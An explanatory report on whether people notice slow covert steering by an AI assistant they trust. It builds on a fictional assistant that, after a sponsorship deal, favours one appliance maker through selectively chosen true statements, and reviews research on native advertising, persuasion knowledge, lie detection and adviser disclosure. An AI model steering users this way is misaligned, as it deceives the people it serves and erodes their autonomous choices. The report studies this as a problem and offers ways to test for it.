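# Can People Detect Slow Manipulation by an AI Assistant They Already Trust?

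## What counts as noticing slow steering

Many people consult an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini every day. The company that runs an assistant can change the advice it gives without visibly changing the interface. It can edit the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) or train the model further. Psychologists, lawyers, marketing researchers and computer scientists have studied whether people notice when advice serves somebody else's purpose. This report concerns slow changes in advice from a source the person already relies on.

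Suppose Ana has used the same assistant for eight months. It plans her meals, tidies her emails and once helped her with a tax form, and it has seldom been wrong. Then the company behind it signs a deal with Norvel, a fictional maker of kitchen appliances. From then on, the assistant lists Norvel's product first whenever it is about as good as a competitor's, and says slightly more about the competitor's faults. Every statement it makes is true. Over the next year Ana buys a kettle, a blender and an oven, all from Norvel, and would tell a friend that she had researched them.

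### Steering, persuasion, advice and bias

Ana is subject to covert steering, which is influence on a person's choices or beliefs towards a goal hidden from that person. It is also gradual steering, because the influence is spread over many interactions that each contribute little. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI manipulation" in nearly the same way, as covert steering by an AI system towards an objective that the user cannot see.

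On this definition, the goal must be hidden, but the influence itself may be in plain view. Ana knows that the assistant is recommending a kettle, but she doesn't know why it recommends this one. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead defines manipulation as hidden influence, which its target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. That is a reasonable account of what is wrong with manipulation, but it is a poor starting point for asking whether people detect it, because any influence they see through counts only as a failed attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses both this view and a rival on which only the intent must be covert.

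One objection to both views is that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though they are obvious. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the tactic nor the aim. This is a serious objection to a theory of all manipulation, but it doesn't apply to covert steering, which is a narrower concept that excludes nagging.

Open persuasion has no hidden goal. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. If the assistant had first told Ana that Norvel pays its owner, and then argued for the kettle, she could have given that argument less weight.

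Honest advice can also change a person's mind, so a changed opinion is not by itself evidence of steering. If Ana changes her opinion because the assistant told her that a rival firm had recalled its kettles, the assistant has not steered her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people's views change without manipulation, often for the better, and that a researcher therefore needs an estimate of the "natural shift" that would have happened anyway.

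Unintended bias is harder to distinguish from steering. If there were no deal and the model praised Norvel because the web pages in its training data did, Ana would read exactly the same sentences. Carroll and colleagues would separate incidental influence from a systematic pattern that serves some outcome. They stress that no human needs to have chosen that outcome. For example, a system trained to maximise viewing time may learn to influence its viewers even though its designers never meant it to. The researchers suggest checking whether a system adapts to keep its influence. If Norvel doubles its prices and the assistant stops mentioning price and starts talking about durability, that looks like a goal. A habit picked up from old web pages would more likely continue unchanged. Ana cannot run this test herself. At most, she can hope to detect the bias, and finding its cause will usually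 take someone with access to the system.

Nothing in the definition requires harm. The kettle may be excellent.

### Sensing, naming, looking inward, resisting

Saying that Ana noticed the steering could mean several things, and studies often don't distinguish between them. She might sense that something is pushing her. She might be able to name the direction or the target, which is always Norvel. She might notice that her own view has changed since last spring. Or she might resist and buy a different kettle.

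People can sense that an assistant is steering them without being able to identify the steering. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 volunteers who had talked to a chatbot with a hidden objective, and one reported feeling that it was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Such a feeling is of limited use, because someone who suspects the assistant is favoring a firm but guesses the wrong one may correct for it in the wrong direction.

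Noticing a change in one's own views is a different task again, because it depends on remembering what one used to think. Ana could spot the run of Norvel recommendations and still regard her high opinion of Norvel as her own. She could also realise that she has become a loyal Norvel customer without connecting this to the assistant. In *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, Chartrand (2005) similarly distinguished awareness of what triggers an automatic mental process, of the process itself, and of its outcome, and argued that researchers should specify which of these a consumer is supposed to lack.

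Resistance concerns what people do, whether or not they notice the steering. Ana may reject the Norvel oven because she dislikes the colour, without noticing any steering, or she may notice it and buy the oven anyway. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) concluded from an experiment on warnings that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be distinct outcomes.

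A single detection score can combine whether people sensed a bias with whether they identified what it favoured. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked people who had just chosen an e-book whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Its main measure of detection is the share of the named products that really were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who reported no bias. An average of 18% could mean that everybody sensed a push but most guessed the products wrong, or that 18% sensed it and named the products perfectly while the rest noticed nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires the separate figures, which the paper also reports.

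### Hits, false alarms and d′

To judge how many people notice an assistant steering them, we need to compare their answers with those of people whose assistant nobody had tampered with. Some people will say they noticed steering whatever the assistant did, and Carroll and colleagues warn that merely asking about influence can prompt a yes. If a newspaper reported that 61% of people noticed, we couldn't interpret that figure without the comparison.

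Detection, accordingly, is a person's judgement that something is steering them, made more often when it is than when it isn't. The share of steered people who say yes is the hit rate. The share of unsteered people who say yes is the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

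d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. A d′ of zero means that the answers give no information about who was steered.

Take 100 steered users, of whom 61 say yes, and 100 unsteered users whose answers vary from one imaginary study to the next:

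| Unsteered users who say yes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 1.45 |
| 58 of 100 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.25 |

The newspaper could print the same headline about all of them. Only in the top row can people tell.

*The impact of influences in a medical screening programme invitation* (Jauernik, Rahbek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people in libraries, parks and squares in and around Copenhagen each received one of seven pamphlets inviting them to screening for an invented disease. One pamphlet was neutral, five used a single tactic each, such as playing down harms or playing on fear, and the last used all five tactics. Readers then said whether the pamphlet was helping them make their own choice or directing them towards a particular one. Of those with the all-tactics pamphlet, 40.0% felt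 directed, compared with 27.7% of those with the neutral one, which gives a d′ of about 0.34. Only 21.7% felt directed by a pamphlet that stated the benefit as a relative reduction in risk (in the style of "half as many deaths", without saying how few deaths there were), fewer than with the neutral text. That group had 69 readers, so the difference is well within chance, and they probably couldn't tell that they were being steered.

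An invitation to screening may never be wholly neutral, so some of the false alarms may have been justified. The comparison still measures whether people noticed the added slant, and mostly they did not. The trial also distinguishes feeling directed from being able to point to a slanted passage. Of the 30 people who felt directed by the all-tactics pamphlet, 22 could point to one, compared with 3 of the 25 who felt directed by a pamphlet whose only tactic was a pre-booked appointment.

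How often people report steering depends on both their sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell steering from honest advice, and their willingness to say yes. A wary group with 93% hits and 69% false alarms has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1, and so does a trusting group with 31% hits and 7% false alarms. The wary group catches three times as much steering only because its members need less evidence before they say yes. Researchers call this threshold the criterion and compute it as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is about −1 for the wary group and +1 for the trusting one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to catching errors in AI-assisted work, concludes that a test "rewards suspicion" if it counts only hits.

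A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite z, so small studies need a correction. The usual one adds a half to the count of yes answers and one to the number of people, which turns 0 false alarms among 20 into 0.5/21, or about 2.4%. The simple formula also assumes that suspicion varies as much among people who were steered as among those who weren't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same assumption in modelling when people accept correct and incorrect AI advice. If each person answers only once, d′ measures how well the group detects steering, but it can't be used to tell whether Ana in particular is good at it.

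### What "gradual" can mean

Sometimes "gradual" just means small doses. The assistant favours Norvel by the same slight amount in every relevant conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment of this kind. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks slipping arguments about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) into relevant conversations, at most once in each.

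The steering can also get stronger over time. In May Norvel is one of four suggestions, by July it heads the list, and by October it is the only name Ana sees. She sees almost no change from one week to the next, but she would see a large one if she had kept May's answers to compare with October's.

The word can also refer to effects that add up, so that Ana thinks a little better of Norvel after each conversation. Steering in small doses doesn't guarantee that her opinion will keep rising. If each conversation raises it by one point out of a hundred, and a fifth of the accumulated gain fades before the next, her opinion levels off five points above where it started, however many years the steering goes on. Only repeated measurement can show whether real opinions keep shifting, level off or return to where they started.

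When steering is slow, each conversation contains little evidence of it, but the evidence accumulates across conversations even where the effects don't. If one conversation supports a d′ of 0.1, an ideal observer who remembered and weighed 100 independent conversations would reach a d′ of 0.1 × √100, or 1.0. Slow steering may therefore leave enough evidence to be detectable in principle, but that evidence is spread over months, and ordinary users don't keep track of it.

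*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean a gradual and often unnoticed shift from a baseline towards a state that a person would not typically reach alone. An assistant with no hidden goal could cause drift merely by agreeing too readily. The paper is a framework of conjectures, and experiments have to check the claim that users are unaware of such shifts.

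### The worry in three premises

The fear about Ana's assistant depends on three claims: that trust makes people less suspicious, that they don't notice small steps, and that influence they don't notice still works.

Trust here means a readiness, built up by earlier experience, to act on someone's advice without checking it. It could raise Ana's criterion, so that she needs more evidence before she suspects the assistant. It could also reduce her sensitivity, because if she no longer looks at other shops, she has nothing to compare the advice with. However, eight months of use have taught Ana how the assistant normally talks, so she might notice a change that a stranger would miss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI reported less awareness of manipulation, but this correlation does not show whether trust reduced their awareness.

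A failure at the other extreme gives some intuitive support to the claim about small steps. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. But the insertions were blatant and off topic, so the episode is weak evidence of whether people would notice a slight slant in an answer to a question about kettles.

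The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers a reason to expect unnoticed influence to still work. Exaggerating one option's merits probably works best on someone who believes the advice is objective, since that person sees no need to discount it. But Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting larger effects would have to raise its topic more often or press it harder, and that either change would make the effort easier to detect. The worry is justified only if all three claims hold for the same person at the same level of steering. It would not be supported by one study in which people miss a tilt too weak to change what they buy and another in which everyone notices a tilt strong enough to do so.

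## Advertisements that look like ordinary content

Ana has seen thousands of advertisements and knows that companies pay for praise. Whether that knowledge would help her with a tilted assistant depends on when people use it, which marketing researchers have studied since the 1990s. Much of their evidence comes from paid articles that look like news. Readers of these articles can overlook the sponsor, much as Ana overlooks Norvel.

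### What a customer knows about being sold to

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their model, an agent tries to persuade a target, who has three kinds of knowledge. Agent knowledge covers the agent's character, competence and aims. Topic knowledge covers the product or issue. Persuasion knowledge covers which tactics exist, how they work on attention, emotion or trust, and whether they are effective and fair.

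Suppose a clerk in a clothes shop tells a customer that a jacket suits him. He takes the remark as an opinion about the jacket until he remembers that the clerk earns commission, and then he hears it as part of a sale. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. The customer might discount the compliment, ask a friend or walk out. He might also decide that the clerk is good at the job and buy the jacket. In their model, all of these responses count as coping, because he is pursuing his own aims, and resisting the sale is only one way to do that.

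According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic. That should help Ana, who knows little about kettles. But people also try harder to evaluate an agent who is new to them, or a familiar one who tries a new tactic. Ana's assistant is familiar and has been making recommendations since the first week, so a Norvel recommendation doesn't look like a new tactic and is less likely to make her evaluate the assistant.

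The model describes what follows once a target recognises a tactic. It takes experiments to find out how often people get that far.

### How many readers spot a paid article

Native advertising is paid content in the style of whatever surrounds it, such as a bank's article about mobile banking in a newspaper's usual layout. A small label is often the only visible difference. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* summarises two experiments on these labels by Wojdynski and Evans. In the first, 7% of people (17 of 242) identified the paid article as advertising, and in the second, 17% did. Readers were seven times as likely to recognise it when the label included "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used a phrase like "brand voice" or "presented by".

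In the second experiment, the researchers also tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle. Readers were also more likely to recognise the advertisement when the label was in the middle. Still, far more readers looked at a label than realised from it that they were reading an advertisement.

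*The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) reports a larger test with a representative sample of 800 American adults. Each read a 515-word article, based on a real Bank of America advertisement, on a page from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* or Vox. After the participants had done an unrelated task, the researchers asked them whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where. Almost half (48%) said it had, but only 9% of those shown a labelled article identified the article itself, so the first question alone would have made detection look about five times as common.

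The label's wording affected how many readers recognized the advertisement. Only 3.4% did when it said "partner content", compared with 9.8% for "sponsored content" and 12.0% for "paid advertisement from" followed by the bank's name. A large label on a red background led 11.0% to recognize it, and a small one in pale grey 5.5%. Adding the bank's logo also seemed to help (10.5% against 6.6%), though chance could more easily explain that difference. Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to recognize the advertisement.

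These are hit rates, but the paper's data also allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. About 62 other people read the same article without a label, under a reporter's byline and with an ordinary display advertisement in the middle. Two of them, about 3%, said that the whole article was advertising. Combined with a hit rate of 9%, that gives a d′ of about 0.5. The estimate is weak because it depends on two people, and they were not entirely wrong, since the text was originally an advertisement. Even so, "partner content" produced barely more recognition than no label at all. Hardly anyone identified the advertisement from its prose alone, and an assistant with a hidden goal would carry no label either.

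The 9% may be too low. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some readers may have taken "advertising" to mean only display advertisements. Many also weren't paying close attention, since only 27% of those who read the Vox version could pick Vox out of five publishers afterwards. Someone about to spend money on an oven would presumably read more carefully. But other studies have also found low recognition. In Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*, Amazeen writes that typically fewer than one in four people can identify a native advertisement in digital news.

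### A motive in mind and attention to spare

People who know about advertising often fail to apply what they know. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) proposed that customers use their knowledge of persuasion only once they infer that a salesperson may have a motive to persuade them. Whether they infer this depends on how readily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they have free. The study compared busy targets of a sales pitch with observers who had nothing else to do. When the motive was easy to think of, both groups used what they knew about persuasion. When it was harder to think of, the busy targets judged the salesperson to be more sincere than the observers did.

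In the proposed explanation, people first form an impression automatically (the clerk seems nice) and then correct it for the circumstances (the clerk wants a sale). The correction takes effort, so a busy person may never make it. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the researchers varied how easily a sales motive came to mind by changing when the clerk gave a compliment, since flattery before a purchase has a more obvious purpose than flattery after it. They could also make busy targets more suspicious by having them think beforehand about persuasion motives in a context unrelated to the sale, but thinking about persuasion tactics in general didn't have this effect.

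Ana is nearly always a busy target, since she consults the assistant while doing something else. She would be closer to an observer if she reread a month of its answers when she had time. Her trust may also make a motive less likely to come to mind. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, people think of a motive more easily when they expect it and have thought of it often and recently. Eight months of useful answers about meals and emails will have given Ana few occasions to think about who pays the company.

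Other research found suspicion where Campbell and Kirmani's account would predict little. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main reported that customers flattered after a purchase reacted more negatively than the situation warranted, and called this the "sinister attribution error". Florida State University (2007) described a study of 102 people buying sunglasses, in which clerks flattered some customers before the sale and others after it, and only chatted with the rest. Discussing the results, Darke concluded that consumers now react negatively by default to anything they see as an attempt to manipulate them.

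These customers may have been less irrational than the label suggests, because a clerk who has made one sale may still want the customer to come back. But shoppers expect clerks to sell, and they may not be as wary of an assistant that helped with their taxes.

### What a label changes besides recognition

Researchers have since tried "Sponsored" labels in chatbots, and human advisers sometimes disclose their commissions, but we know most about labels on media content. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers with 57 distinct data sets. It expressed each result as a correlation between the presence of a disclosure and people's response, where zero means the disclosure made no difference.

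| Response | Average correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.257 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or critical reading | 0.110 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.132 |
| Attitude towards the brand | −0.108 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.023 (not significant) |

With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.255 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, and one of −0.108 to about a fifth. Labels therefore increased people's recognition of advertising more than they reduced its effect, and they hardly changed people's intention to buy. The individual results varied much more than sampling error would explain, so a particular label could do much better or worse than these averages.

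Some of that variation came from wording. Disclosures that included the word "advertising" had a correlation of 0.418 with recognition, compared with 0.204 for the rest. Those that mentioned the intent to persuade had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding that intent, compared with 0.203 for the rest. Timing had no clear effect on recognition, but it affected how people judged the source. Disclosures that came after the content reduced credibility much more than those at other times (−0.423, against −0.014), perhaps because readers resented finding out late.

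Eisend and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate recognising an advertisement from understanding what it is for. Recognition made people remember the brand better but had no reliable overall effect on their attitude towards it (−0.023). Understanding the persuasive intent made their attitude clearly worse (−0.326). So a reader can recognise an article as advertising and think no less of the product. The model rests on correlations, however, and people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to notice that its articles are meant to persuade them.

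van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs*, looked at what readers do with this understanding. In the first of two experiments, 118 students read a post on a fictitious food blog about a casserole made with a branded mix. For half of them, a bold line in the middle of the post announced that the brand had paid for it "to persuade you". These students were more inclined to see the post as advertising, and the more a student saw it that way, the more he or she mentally argued against it. Across both experiments, readers resisted through counterarguments and through irritation. The disclosure gave them both the fact of payment and its purpose, which is much more than "partner content" conveys.

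Research on *persuasion knowledge* beyond disclosures has had similar results. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis of more than 25 years of work on the persuasion knowledge model, reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge led to more coping and less favourable views of marketers' actions, although the findings varied considerably.

Readers who recognise an advertisement can think less of the publisher as well as the brand. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, while those who missed it rated it at 4.46, about the same as people who saw the unlabelled article with a display advertisement (4.39). Readers weren't randomly assigned to recognise the advertisement, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. But the publisher seems to have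 lost no credibility with the readers who failed to notice. *Saving Media or Trading on Trust*, by Amazeen and Muddiman, found that established publishers lost less goodwill than online ones, a difference that Amazeen and Wojdynski did not find. If reputation does reduce the loss, trust could protect a source even after people notice what it is doing.

### Seeing through a tactic and responding to it anyway

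Flattery can work on people who know it is insincere. HKUST (2010) described experiments by Chan and Sengupta in which participants read a department store's leaflet praising their fashion sense. The compliment was impersonal and its purpose was obvious. Participants then chose between a coupon for that store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose at once, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later.

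Chan and Sengupta argue that people corrected their opinion of the store but kept the pleasant feeling underneath. When asked to choose immediately, they could apply the correction. Three days later, the correction came to mind less easily, but the feeling remained. In another of their experiments, participants who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more highly than those who could take their time. This fits Campbell and Kirmani's view that correction takes effort.

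The delay is worrying for slow steering because Ana might notice on Monday that the assistant is oddly keen on Norvel, discount its advice that day, and still order the blender on Thursday. Researchers who tested for detection on Monday would count her as a success. But the coupon experiment involved only one leaflet and one interval, so it can't show whether such feelings build up over dozens of mild recommendations.

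Recognising a tactic can make a seller more credible. In *Priming skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson point out that persuasion knowledge includes knowing which tactics deserve trust. For example, a shopper who understands why a firm offers a long guarantee may reasonably think better of the firm. Isaac and Grayson argue that researchers have often prompted persuasion knowledge with material that invites scepticism, which biases participants towards the sceptical part of what they know. Eisend and colleagues cite earlier work by the same pair, in which people who drew on their persuasion knowledge viewed a persuader favourably if the tactic was credible.

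That is a good reason not to treat lower trust as a measure of detection. Suppose Ana's assistant mentions one drawback of every Norvel product. She might recognise this as a way of seeming balanced, approve of it, and trust the recommendation more. Her judgement of the tactic would be sensible, but she still wouldn't know about the deal.

### Conditions to check against an assistant

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, observe that the field's strength lies in traditional media advertising and argue that researchers should extend it to content marketing. A personal assistant is further away still. A native advertisement is at least a separate article that somebody can label, whereas a slanted kettle recommendation may sit in the middle of an otherwise honest answer. The advertising evidence suggests five conditions under which people recognise persuasion,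 each of which researchers could test with an assistant:

1. The person can see some sign of it. Researchers could give readers single answers from steered and unsteered assistants and ask them to point to the slant. If they can't, Ana has little chance of finding it in one conversation.
2. A motive comes to mind. Researchers could tell half the users beforehand that a sponsor may be paying the company, without naming the sponsor. If this only makes people more suspicious, false alarms will rise along with hits and d′ will stay where it was.
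3. The person has attention to spare. Users could judge a conversation while completing a task and again later at leisure, and outsiders could judge the same transcript. Campbell and Kirmani's results predict that the users will do worst while they are busy, unless the motive is obvious.
4. The person understands the purpose as well as the category. "Was any of this advertising?" and "What was it trying to get you to do?" need separate answers, because in Eisend and colleagues' model only understanding of intent lowered people's opinion of the brand.
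5. The person has met the tactic before. In the disclosure studies, labels improved recognition among adults (0.300) but hardly at all among children and adolescents (0.019), who have had less time to learn how advertising works. Adults may be similarly inexperienced with assistants that steer, and a study could check whether those who have already caught one are better at catching the next.

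## Advisers and partners people already trust

The advertising studies mostly tested how people respond to strangers, such as a shop clerk or a bank promoting an article. Ana has eight months of history with her assistant, and the worry that it could slowly manipulate her depends on the assumption that such a history makes people less suspicious. Psychologists have tested a version of this assumption on friends and couples, and economists have studied financial advisers and their clients.

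### Closeness and confidence

Vrij (2004) found no real support for the idea that people detect lies more easily in friends or lovers than in strangers. A long relationship could help in principle, because a wife, for example, has seen her husband tell the truth thousands of times and knows how he looks when he does. Vrij also reports that people get better at judging a stranger once they have seen how that stranger reacts when telling the truth.

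In 1986 McCornack and Parks proposed an explanation and tested it on dating couples. They argued that as two people grow closer, each becomes more confident that they can tell when the other is lying. That confidence leads them to believe the other wouldn't lie, so they stop checking. In the study, closer partners tended to be more confident, more confident partners tended to presume more honesty, and those who presumed more honesty tended to be worse at judging whether the other was lying.

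Some of the lost accuracy may come from how researchers test it. Laboratory tests usually contain about as many lies as truths, whereas people presumably hear fewer lies than truths at home. Suppose Tom and Maria are equally good at telling lies from truths (d′ = 0.5), but Maria is more trusting. Tom suspects 60% of lies and 40% of truths, while Maria suspects 23% of lies and 11% of truths. Tom is right 60% of the time however many lies they hear. Maria is right 56% of the time if half of what they hear is false, and 86% of the time if only one statement in twenty is false. Her trust therefore makes her more accurate than Tom at home, although she misses more than three-quarters of the lies.

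Other evidence suggests that people are better at detecting deception by those they know best. In *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, intimates were generally more accurate than friends at detecting deception about both facts and emotions, and wives were more accurate than husbands. Accuracy was not significantly related to how good people said their marriage was. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, cite earlier research in which close partners seemed better than more distant acquaintances at detecting real lies and told each other fewer lies.

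So closeness seems to make people more willing to believe a partner, but its effect on their ability to tell lies from truth is unsettled. Trust in a partner may be well founded if partners lie to each other less. Ana's trust had a sound basis too, but she formed it before the company signed the deal with Norvel. She can infer little from her eight good months with the assistant now that its owner has a different incentive.

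### Believing by default

This may not require a romantic relationship. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then the thought of a lie doesn't occur to them. He considers this default useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. The idea grew out of his first deception experiment, in which he and McCornack raised people's suspicion and found that they still leaned towards belief.

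Sánchez and colleagues list the triggers in Levine's theory, which include an apparent motive to lie, behaviour that looks dishonest, a story that contradicts itself or what the listener knows, and information from a third party. A strong enough trigger makes the listener scrutinise the message, sometimes long after hearing it. A Norvel recommendation has no obvious trigger. It contains no false statement for Ana to contradict, and the motive comes from a contract she has never seen.

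Behaviour would be a poor guide to deception even if Ana could see and hear the assistant. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, compared four meta-analyses and found that only two cues, higher vocal pitch and wider pupils, consistently separated lies from truths. Eye contact barely distinguished the two. Among cues studied at least ten times, the largest differences between liars and truth-tellers were 0.30 standard deviations. A text assistant has no voice or pupils, so Ana would have to rely on wording alone.

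The main rival to Levine's theory is Street's adaptive lie detector account, which treats belief as an informed guess. When people have no good evidence about a particular statement, they fall back on what they know about statements in general, which is that most are true. Levine and Street (2024) describe this in *Lie–truth judgments* as Bayesian reasoning, in which people weigh each piece of information by how informative they think it is.

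A rough calculation shows why such a person would usually believe. In Bond and DePaulo's large meta-analysis of laboratory studies, people judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Suppose Ana thinks that 5% of assistants tilt their advice, and she starts to feel uneasy about hers. If her unease is no more reliable than those judgements, it should raise her estimate only to about 6%. She could reasonably keep trusting the assistant, though her trust would be mistaken if it were one that tilts its advice.

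Both theories predict that Ana will mostly believe what she reads, so her belief alone makes it hard to tell them apart. They differ more clearly on how general information affects her trust. If she learns that half of all assistants take sponsors' money, Street's theory predicts that she should doubt every recommendation more. Under Levine's theory, the news must first prompt her to consider deception, and she may have stopped thinking about it by the time she shops for a blender.

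People may also notice more than they admit. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that calling someone a liar can damage the accuser's reputation, especially if the accusation is mistaken, and argue that indirect measures may pick up deception that people miss when asked directly. Accusing a chatbot carries less social risk, so people answering an anonymous questionnaire about one should be less likely to hide their suspicions out of politeness.

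### How lies come to light

In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. According to *How People Really Suspect Lies* (Masip and Sánchez, 2019), behaviour at the time of the lie played a part in only 11% of discoveries in the 2002 sample of 194 lies. People had mostly found out from somebody else, physical evidence or a confession, or because the lie clashed with something they already knew.

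Novotny, Carr and colleagues (2018), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, repeated the study but asked half of the students about a lie they had merely suspected. The answers were very different:

| What the student relied on | Discovered lies (75) | Suspected lies (83) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 37.3% | 19.3% |
| A third party | 36.0% | 7.2% |
| A confession | 14.7% | 1.2% |
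| A clash with earlier knowledge | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| Behaviour or wording at the time | 1.3% | 43.4% |
| A combination | 4.0% | 10.8% |

Novotny and colleagues concluded that behaviour usually makes people suspect a lie and harder evidence then confirms it. Masip and Sánchez agreed that behaviour mattered far more for suspecting a lie than for discovering one, but objected that it was not the main source even of suspicions, because outside information contributed to 57% of them. When they pooled the available studies, outside information had contributed to 84% of discoveries.

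That finding isn't universal. In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) asked 70 students how they had detected lies, and the students mentioned behaviour more often than outside information. Many seem to have listed everything that made them suspicious as well as what confirmed the lie. One student became suspicious when a friend kept dodging questions about a visit to the doctor, but learned the truth from the friend's sister.

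People also tend to discover lies slowly. Bloomsbury's online teaching material reports that about 25% of lies came to light within a day, another 41% within a month, and 17% later than that, with the rest unaccounted for. These figures probably come from Park's sample, because the percentages match whole numbers out of 194. Memory may distort the figures, since people probably remember a lie that fooled them for months better than one that lasted ten minutes.

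Sánchez and colleagues reduced that problem by having 25 students report each lie as they discovered it over ten weeks. The students reported 67 lies, of which they caught 43% within ten minutes and 21% after two days or more. In 61% of cases, the student had suspected nothing before discovering the lie, usually through evidence such as a photograph. Including four other students who found no lies, each person caught about one every four weeks on average. Other research suggests that people tell one or two lies a day on average, so the students probably missed many. The diaries can't show how many, because the students could report only the lies they discovered.

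All this research concerns lies, but Ana's assistant steers her by choosing which true things to say. A photograph from a party can disprove someone's claim that they stayed home to study, but checking a true statement about a kettle's handle would not reveal the steering. Outside evidence could still expose the deal, for instance if a former employee leaked the contract or a journalist found it in the company's accounts. Ana would then learn about the steering all at once, perhaps years after it began, without having noticed anything in the answers themselves.

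Knowing a speaker's incentives can help people judge honesty much more accurately. Sánchez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bond and others in which people who saw only a speaker's behaviour judged honesty correctly 51% of the time. People who also knew whether the speaker had an incentive to lie were right 76% of the time, and people who knew only the incentive were right 97% of the time. Watching the speaker apparently distracted people from the incentive, which was better information. The 97% figure is so high because the incentives in that experiment almost entirely determined who lied. Someone who knows that a kettle recommendation is sponsored still has to decide how far to discount it, because the sponsorship doesn't show whether the kettle is good.

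### Advisers who admit a conflict

Regulators often try to inform clients by making advisers declare their interests. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure. If disclosure works, a client who trusts an adviser can keep the useful part of the advice and discount the part shaped by the adviser's interests.

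*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest. Some participants estimated the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who could examine it closely. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was high. The researchers told estimators about this conflict in one condition but not in the other.

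People who knew of an adviser's conflict of interest didn't discount the advice as much as they should have. Disclosure also made the advisers exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and that they inflated their figures to offset the discount they expected.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave a client worse off. In an invented example, a client guesses how much money is in a jar that holds $15. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict tells her $18, and she takes off $1 and guesses $17, which is $2 too high. After disclosure, the adviser says $23, and she takes off $4 and guesses $19, which is $4 too high. A researcher who measured only her scepticism would conclude that the disclosure had worked, because she discounted the advice four times as much.

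Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, confirmed both the moral licence and the strategic exaggeration in further experiments. They also found that showing clients biased and unbiased advice side by side helped them discount the biased advice properly.

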